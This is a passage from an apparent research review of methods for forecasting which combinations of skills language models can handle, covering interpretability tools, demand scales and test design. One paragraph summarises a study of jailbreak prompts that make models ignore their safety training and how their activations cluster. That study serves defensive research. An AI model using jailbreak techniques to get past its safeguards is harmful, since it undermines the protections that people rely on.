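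The steering results raise doubt about whether the directions are skills. Adding the first direction to Llama's activations raised the share of MATH-500 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts from 71.0% to 75.8%. Pushing the activations the opposite way also raised it, to 74.2%. If one end of the direction were a skill the problems needed, moving away from it should not have helped. One push lowered the uncertainty in the model's output and the other raised it, so the direction does affect the model. But part of the gain may come from disturbing the activations in any direction, and steering along a random direction would help check this.

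Kang and colleagues also studied *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They collected 1,494 from 32 papers and found that supposedly different families of attack overlapped heavily in a Mistral model's activations, though a two-dimensional plot can exaggerate overlap. In one test, the model refused 498 of about 2,000 attacks after training on 100 jailbreaks spread widely across the activation space, compared with 461 after training on 100 chosen at random. The gain is small, and the test doesn't show whether choosing jailbreaks by human categories would have worked as well.

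Principal component analysis poses a larger problem for a forecaster because it forces the directions to be at right angles. If a model's skills share internal mechanisms, the method will return mixtures of them. It also ranks directions by how much the solutions differ along them, but the model may not rely most on the directions that rank highest. Because the solutions came from an existing data set, the activations show how each model represents mathematics it reads, and it may organise its own problem-solving differently. Kang and colleagues used the directions to steer models and select data, not to forecast accuracy on held-out combinations.

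### Variables that control the answer

Interventions can identify parts that a model actually uses. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such parts help predict when a model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

Some methods start from a proposed account of how a model solves a task. For example, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The proposed account is that the model works out whether the right name came first or second, then uses that position, the *causal variable*, to retrieve the name. To find the variable, an existing search method runs the model on pairs of sentences, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and adjusts which part it copies until the answer changes as the account predicts. The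 search has found the variable if copying that part from a run where the right name came second into a run where it came first makes the model give the second name.

Huang and colleagues then propose two ways to judge a model's answer to a new question. In *counterfactual simulation*, they copy the variable's value from the model's run on the new question into its runs on several questions it answered correctly. If the copied value reliably leads to the answer it should, they predict that the model's answer to the new question is right. In *value probing*, they train a simple classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the activations, and treat the classifier's confidence as a sign that the model's answer is right. Value probing takes less compute because it does not need the extra runs.

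They tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, under ten changes to the inputs that made the model less accurate. The table shows one change for each task. Each number is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The first two methods in the table are existing ones. One uses the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the other uses a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones.

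| Task and change | Model's own probability | Probe for right and wrong | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Which name comes next? New language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Recalling a fact. New worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Exam questions. Distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
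| Following an instruction. Reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 input changes and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Its advantage was largest on the price and name tasks, where researchers understand the steps well. On exam questions with unchanged inputs, the model's own probability did slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.79. Those questions range from algebra to international law, and the only structure the researchers could propose for all of them was choosing between lettered options.

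This is some of the best evidence that knowing a model's units helps predict its behaviour, but it doesn't solve the evaluator's problem. The researcher has to propose the variables before the search begins, so the method tests a list without generating one. The search also assumes that each variable lies along straight directions in the activations. Finally, the changes affected features such as currency symbols and wording while the task stayed the same, whereas a held-out combination changes the task.

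Like the forecasts from function vectors described earlier, the method would break the rules of a prediction evaluation because it needs activations from running the model on the test question. A forecaster could use it on the initial questions to learn which variables the model relies on, but would then need another way to predict whether the model will compute them correctly on the held-out questions.

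Huang and colleagues argue that only the parts a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour on new inputs, but their own results show that not all of those parts do. Some activations in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it makes a mistake later. The bracket networks from the first section are an exception to the claim that only used parts are predictive, because the attention heads that tracked nesting predicted which rule a network would follow even when they did not cause it to follow that rule.

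### Whether a model has one true set of units

All these methods require the researcher to make choices, such as how to rotate the factors or which variables to search for. If a model has one true set of units, better methods should converge on it. Researchers disagree about whether such a set exists.

The dispute has centred on *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. The researcher sets the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would have these properties.

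To test whether dictionaries were complete, Leask and colleagues trained eight of them, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction of the layer's activity, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. One such entry, in the dictionary of 1,536, responded to the phrase "make sure". Other entries made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. These were often finer versions of existing entries.

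The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary to test whether the entries could be divided. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries, so the breakdowns are rough. But they carry information, since a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time.

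Leask and colleagues use an invented example to explain why large dictionaries contain such composites. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six entries can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a single entry for "blue square". Training rewards using fewer entries, so it favours the composite.

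The same pressure could mislead an evaluator who holds out blue squares, because the larger dictionary would make "blue square" look like a single unit even though the network represents colour and shape separately. The problem could also affect some of the examples in the first section. Lindsey and colleagues found their features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, whose dictionary size the researcher also chooses. Their experiments show that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 affects the model's answers, but they don't show that a dictionary of another size would have divided addition in the same way.

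The study covers only two small models, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest looking for these units in other ways or choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task.

One alternative is to divide the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, so the weights are the natural place to look for them. The most developed version of this approach is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026). They split each weight matrix of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into many simple pieces that add up to the original. A second network learns to identify which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. The decomposition is trained so that few pieces are needed and removing any of the others, fully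 or partly, hardly changes the output. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), chose these removals at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the removals that most damage the output.

This makes it hard for the method to produce units that the model doesn't have. Suppose it split one real mechanism into many narrow pieces, each for a particular kind of text, and marked only one as needed at a time. The test would sometimes leave several of the supposedly unneeded pieces switched on, and their combined effect would distort the output. In the experiments, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, whereas transcoders used more entries whenever more were available.

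The stable number of pieces is an advantage over dictionaries, whose apparent units depend on the dictionary's size. But a stable number doesn't guarantee a unique set, and the pieces don't fully account for the model. With only the pieces marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of "unneeded" pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can reduce this problem, but don't expect or want to eliminate it. They think that pieces matter to different degrees, and that a shorter description that fails in very rare cases can be better than a complete one.

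The pieces are also smaller than what most evaluators would call a skill. For example, one piece responds to forms of the verb "to be". The model uses about 205 pieces at each position. The researchers can group pieces into larger components, but the result depends on a setting they did not tune carefully. So even if the pieces turn out to be unique, an evaluator who wanted to call one group "addition" would still have to decide which pieces belong in it.

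### Forecasting without the model's units

A forecaster may not need to find the units a model uses if an external list of skills predicts well enough. The strongest evidence for this is in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025). They wrote 18 scales, drawing partly on human psychology, to rate what a question demands. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, several areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. Each runs from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale.

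A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because the second demand exceeds its ability. To make predictions, the researchers trained a standard statistical model on each language model's results, using the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text: a fine-tuned Llama model and one that used an average of the question's word embeddings.

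The table shows averages over 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The measure is the same as in the previous table.

| Held back from the predictor | Demand scales | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales did no better than the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities differed from the real success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. The method did not require looking inside any of the models. By contrast, the list of 100 skills in SkillEval, described earlier, predicted individual answers on new benchmarks no better than chance. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a scale that measures how much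 of an ability a question needs may transfer better than a label that records only whether the ability is needed.

Zhou and colleagues also found that 11 broader scales, or just 6 of the original ones, predicted almost as well as the full set. Forecasters can therefore use fewer scales with little loss. But if quite different divisions of ability predict about equally well, good predictions can't show which of them the model uses.

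Another study, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark questions that can stand in for the whole benchmark. In Zhou and colleagues' study, forecasts based on the scales were weaker for models that reason before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the result fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the range of questions, including too few very hard ones, and expect better coverage to help. Both models are now old, and current ones would need much harder questions.

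Held-out combinations of skills would be a harder test for the scales than new benchmarks. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so a predictor can do well by recognising general difficulty. In a test built from pairs of familiar skills, many questions may make nearly the same demands. A rater would probably give 236 + 125 and 246 + 155 the same level for quantitative reasoning, so the scales would predict the same success rate for both. But Mistral-7B got the first digit right every time on sums like 236 + 125, and only 77% of the time on sums like 246 + 155.

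## Building a test that tolerates the mismatch

An evaluator who can't identify a model's units can still design a test that depends less on guessing them correctly. Researchers have tried several of the necessary techniques, but they were studying how models learn, not how well people can predict what models will do. That the techniques would also help in prediction evaluations is an inference from their results.

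### Teaching the model new parts

Evaluators rarely know which combinations a model has already seen. One solution is to teach the model new skills, so that the evaluator controls every example of them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 operations on strings of characters, such as rotating a string or removing its vowels. Each operation had a name, such as func_16, that gave no clue to what it did.

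In the first stage of training, Llama 3.1 (8B) saw the code for each function and worked out its output. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on what was left, so it had to learn what each function name meant. For the second stage, they split the functions into two groups and trained the model on one group with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. They then tested the model on nested functions from the other group, which it had learned in the first stage but never practised combining.

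| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The model in the first row scored about 90% on single functions, so multiplying the accuracies would have predicted 81% for two. Because the researchers had taught the model these functions, they could rule out a missing skill as the main cause of its failures. On three nested functions, more than half of this model's answers ignored the nesting altogether. Training on pairs eliminated that error, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in single functions.

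The made-up names guarantee new questions, but not new operations. Rotating and reversing strings are common programming exercises, and the model had probably seen programs that do both. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by pretraining a network only on rules for replacing symbols, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it wrote. But such a network has none of the skills people care about.

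Even an invented list needs checking. Yuan and colleagues describe their functions as unique and impossible to break down, but two of them rotate a string and always give the same result, one by slicing and the other with a loop. Two others repeat a string, and another two interlace a pair of strings. If a model were trained on one function of such a pair and tested on the other, the "held-out" function would be a practised one under another name. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, reused the list but cut it to 21 functions by removing duplicates and functions that left most inputs unchanged. They kept a question only if every function in it affected the final answer, and they put all orderings of the same functions on the same side of the split. Any evaluator could adopt these rules with little effort.

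A list of functions also leaves out how they connect. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added ten "routing mechanisms" to 24 of the functions. These determine which earlier results a step receives, for example only the last one or the last two joined together. When the researchers left one mechanism out of reinforcement learning, the model did worse on new combinations that needed that mechanism, although it had practised all the functions. An evaluator who lists only functions could mistake this for a failure to combine them.

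Teaching each skill separately may not be enough. Kong and colleagues started with a model that solved 4.8% of unfamiliar chains of four functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of training on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did nothing for chained algebra problems unless the model had first seen some two-part examples, a result it notes is in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that its reinforcement learning used chains of three to five parts. A model that had not seen simpler examples would almost never solve these, so it would rarely earn a reward. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who installs skills has to decide how much the model practices combining them, and the score will depend on that decision.

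Skills that an evaluator trains into a model may also behave differently from those the model learned in ordinary training. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why their models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts learned separately. A test built only from invented facts or skills could therefore underestimate a model's ability.

Some tests fall between those that use invented skills and those that use real ones. In *OMEGA*, models often scored above 69% on each of two trained mathematical skills alone but almost always failed when a problem needed both. Shin and colleagues took 189 short Python functions from programming benchmarks, kept the 106 that their model could write reliably, and joined them in chains of three. Such tests are closer to real work, but the evaluator no longer knows what the model saw in pretraining.

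### Checking each part before combining it

Most tests check that a model has each skill before they count a failure to combine them, but the check can be too weak. *Composition Collapse* (2026) counts a question about combined facts only if the model consistently gets each fact right on its own. This rule removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed a looser check.

A model can have high average accuracy and still get one kind of case wrong nearly every time. Shin and colleagues trained a small network to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. They made long training strings by joining two short ones and labelled each with the longest run in either half. The network had high overall accuracy, but it did badly when a run crossed the join. If that run was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero.

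Random sampling can easily miss this kind of problem. Among 50 random three-digit sums, about five would have the ambiguous carry that causes errors in Mistral-7B, and the model would get the first digit wrong in only one or two of them. It would be better to sort the questions into kinds and test equal numbers of each. This works only for kinds that the evaluator thinks of, so it also helps to look for patterns in the errors.

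An evaluator can also check whether different versions of a skill are interchangeable. The soft prompts in the replacement test were not. An evaluator who can train the model could repeat that test with invented functions by teaching one operation under two names and swapping the names in the final test. The accidental duplicates in Yuan and colleagues' list would have suited this. An evaluator who can only ask questions could present the same sum in a table and in a sentence, first alone and then as part of a larger task. If the format affects only the larger task, the evaluator should not treat "addition" as one part. Both proposals are untested.

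### Covering enough combinations

The number of combinations in a model's training data can matter more than the number of examples. The clearest evidence comes from *diffusion models*, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple drawings in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, specifying which shape, colour, size, position, rotation or number of objects to draw.

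For each pair of skills, the researchers made a grid of every combination of values. Four shapes and eight colours, for example, give 32 combinations. They trained on some of these and tested on the rest, making sure every value appeared in at least one training combination. If no training image were red, a request for a red triangle would test an unknown colour rather than a new pairing.

With the total number of images fixed, accuracy rose as the images covered more combinations, even though each combination had fewer examples. Adding images without adding combinations did not consistently help. The researchers also varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time.

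| Colours each shape appeared in during training (average) | Settings tested | Held-out combinations drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38% and 42% |
| 4 | 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 6 | 100% in every setting |

The threshold of six is approximate, because the total number of combinations explained the results almost as well as the number per shape. It also does not apply to every pair of skills. When the training set included 75% of the combinations of shape and number, the models got the shape right in only 10% of held-out cases and the number right in 46%. In most of their images, the objects touched and merged, so keeping objects apart may be a skill missing from the list.

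Sethi and colleagues also tested whether the skills were separate by asking for a value outside the training range for one skill and checking whether accuracy on the others fell. In a model trained on four skills, an unfamiliar position lowered accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% and on size to 79.5%, while colour stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size had no effect on the other three. The model had evidently not learned position as an independent skill. The check requires only the model's outputs, so an evaluator could try something similar with a language model, though nobody has shown that it works as well there. For instance, the evaluator could use unusually large numbers and see whether the model also starts to misread tables.

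These models are tiny, and someone testing a finished language model can't choose its pretraining data. The evaluator can still choose how many combinations to include in a model's extra training, or in the initial results a forecaster sees. Reporting scores at several levels of coverage would show how much they depend on this choice. However, more coverage leaves fewer combinations for the final test and makes that test easier.

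Making sure that every value appears in training also covers only the values on the designer's list. In the earlier file-format example, every input and output format appeared in training, but a difference of 0 never did.

### Splits from rival lists

An evaluator could guard against this by writing two or more skill lists, building a split from each, and checking whether the forecaster does well on all of them. This proposal is also untested, but Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison when they looked at how 18 splits ranked the same models, and they found little agreement. Splits of datasets written by people agreed better with each other (0.54) than splits of computer-generated datasets (0.22), which is a reason to include human-written questions, though there were only two datasets of each kind.

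An evaluator can build a rival list without looking inside the model. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) label each instruction in a dataset with the skills it needs, link skills that occur together, and repeatedly merge closely linked groups. They use the resulting hierarchy to write training data, but an evaluator could use it to decide which skills to treat as one part. Skills that often occur together are also the most likely to have merged into one unit in the model, though the labels still come from outside it.

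An invented example shows what a second split can add. Suppose a model gets 95% of ordinary questions right and 50% of a hard kind. The evaluator's list groups the two kinds together, and 10% of the questions in its split are hard. A rival list separates them, and half of the questions in its split are hard. One forecaster knows only the average from earlier tests, 90.5%, and gives that probability for every question. Another knows about the two kinds and gives 95% for ordinary questions and 50% for hard ones. The table shows their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

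| Forecaster | Evaluator's split | Rival split |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the average | 0.086 | 0.232 |
| Knows the two kinds of question | 0.068 | 0.149 |
| Says 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On the evaluator's split, the two informed forecasters are only 0.018 apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in a short test. On the rival split, the gap is 0.083, and the forecaster who knows only the average barely beats someone who says 50% every time. The gap is more informative than either score because the rival split's questions are harder to predict.

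The evaluator should choose the lists before seeing any forecasts and report every result. Otherwise the evaluator could easily pick the list that makes the developer look good or bad. Each extra list requires more questions, and the lists may all miss the same thing, so a forecaster who does well on all of them could still be wrong about the model's units.

### Asking forecasters for their own list

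Forecasters may understand a model better than the evaluator does, and a test built on the evaluator's list can hide this. To prevent that, the evaluator can ask forecasters to write down, before they see the questions, which parts they think the model uses, which kinds of case each part handles badly, and how they forecast from these. The evaluator can then include questions where the forecaster's list and the evaluator's lead to different predictions.

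Countdown, the number puzzle mentioned earlier, shows where such questions might come from. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* found that models had lasting trouble with solutions nested on the right, such as A − (B / (C − D)). An evaluator who lists only operations and nesting depth would expect this solution to be as hard as ((A − B) / C) − D, because both are the same in those respects. A forecaster who listed left-nested and right-nested solutions separately would predict a difference.

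Choosing questions this way greatly reduces the number a test needs. Suppose one list implies 64% accuracy and the other 32%. With about 50 independent questions, the measured accuracy will be closer to the wrong figure only about 1% of the time. If the lists imply 64% and 60%, the same reliability takes more than 3,000 questions.

Chan suggests having a judge grade the reasoning behind forecasts, and a list written in advance would give that judge something definite to check. It would also help expose forecasters who trained a similar model and copied its results, since they might be unable to describe the parts. But a forecaster could submit a list so vague or so long that it fits any outcome, so the evaluator would have to limit its length and require a probability for each kind of question. Nobody seems to have tried this with forecasts of AI models, so how well it would work is unknown.

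### Who could run these checks

Many of these checks need close access to the model, and the developer controls that access. Running them could also show the developer what is in the test.

| Check | Access the evaluator needs | What the developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching new skills or swapping versions of one | Permission to train a copy of the model | The invented skills |
| Testing each skill on several kinds of case | Permission to ask questions | Which skills and cases the test covers |
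| Comparing splits from rival lists | Permission to ask questions, after the forecasts are final | Nothing in advance |
| Comparing the forecaster's list with the evaluator's | The forecaster's written list | Where the lists disagree, if the developer sees the questions early |

A developer could run all of these checks on its own models. Chan thinks there is less incentive to cheat when a developer tests itself than when a regulator is involved, so internal trials would be a sensible start. When an approval depends on the result, an outside body should choose the questions and run the test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, identify conflicts of interest as a central problem when companies assess their own models, along with the information and expertise that evaluators need. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says independent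 evaluations complement developers' own by giving a fuller picture of a model's abilities and risks. A government institute or an outside evaluator with permission to train a copy could run every check in the table.

The evaluator can't keep everything about the test secret from the forecaster. A reasonable rule would be to disclose the list of primitives, the model's score on each and the scoring method in advance. The evaluator would describe the held-out combinations only after the developer had handed over a fixed copy of the model, and only in the monitored setting that Chan proposes. The evaluator could publish the questions after scoring and use new ones in the next test. Invented skills make this easier, since new names and functions take little effort to create. But training the copy on these skills changes it, so a forecast about the copy may not hold for the model that the developer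 releases.

### The case for keeping a list of real tasks

Evaluators have a good reason to keep their list even when the model divides the work differently. Users want a translated contract or a working program and don't care which units produce it. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can carry one out. Chan notes that understanding how a model generalises in one use may not transfer to another, which favours testing the high-stakes uses directly, while simpler artificial settings may give clearer insights that are not immediately relevant to real use. A list of tasks also stays the same from one model to the next, so evaluators can compare results, whereas a list of units might need rewriting for every model. A list made without looking inside any model can also predict quite well, as the 18 demand scales did.

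This argument is strongest when the test resembles the model's actual use. If one sum in ten is hard for a model both in the test and in practice, its average score is the right figure for users, whatever units it has learned. The average becomes misleading when the mix of easy and hard sums changes, such as when people start adding four numbers but the test added only two. Held-out combinations are meant to test new situations like this, so evaluators who use them can't assume the mix will stay the same.

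An evaluator could therefore use the list of real tasks to decide what to test and how much to weight each result, and use rival lists to decide which combinations to hold back. The regulator would still get a score for adding up an invoice, but the test would include enough sums with ambiguous carries to show whether the developer had known about them.
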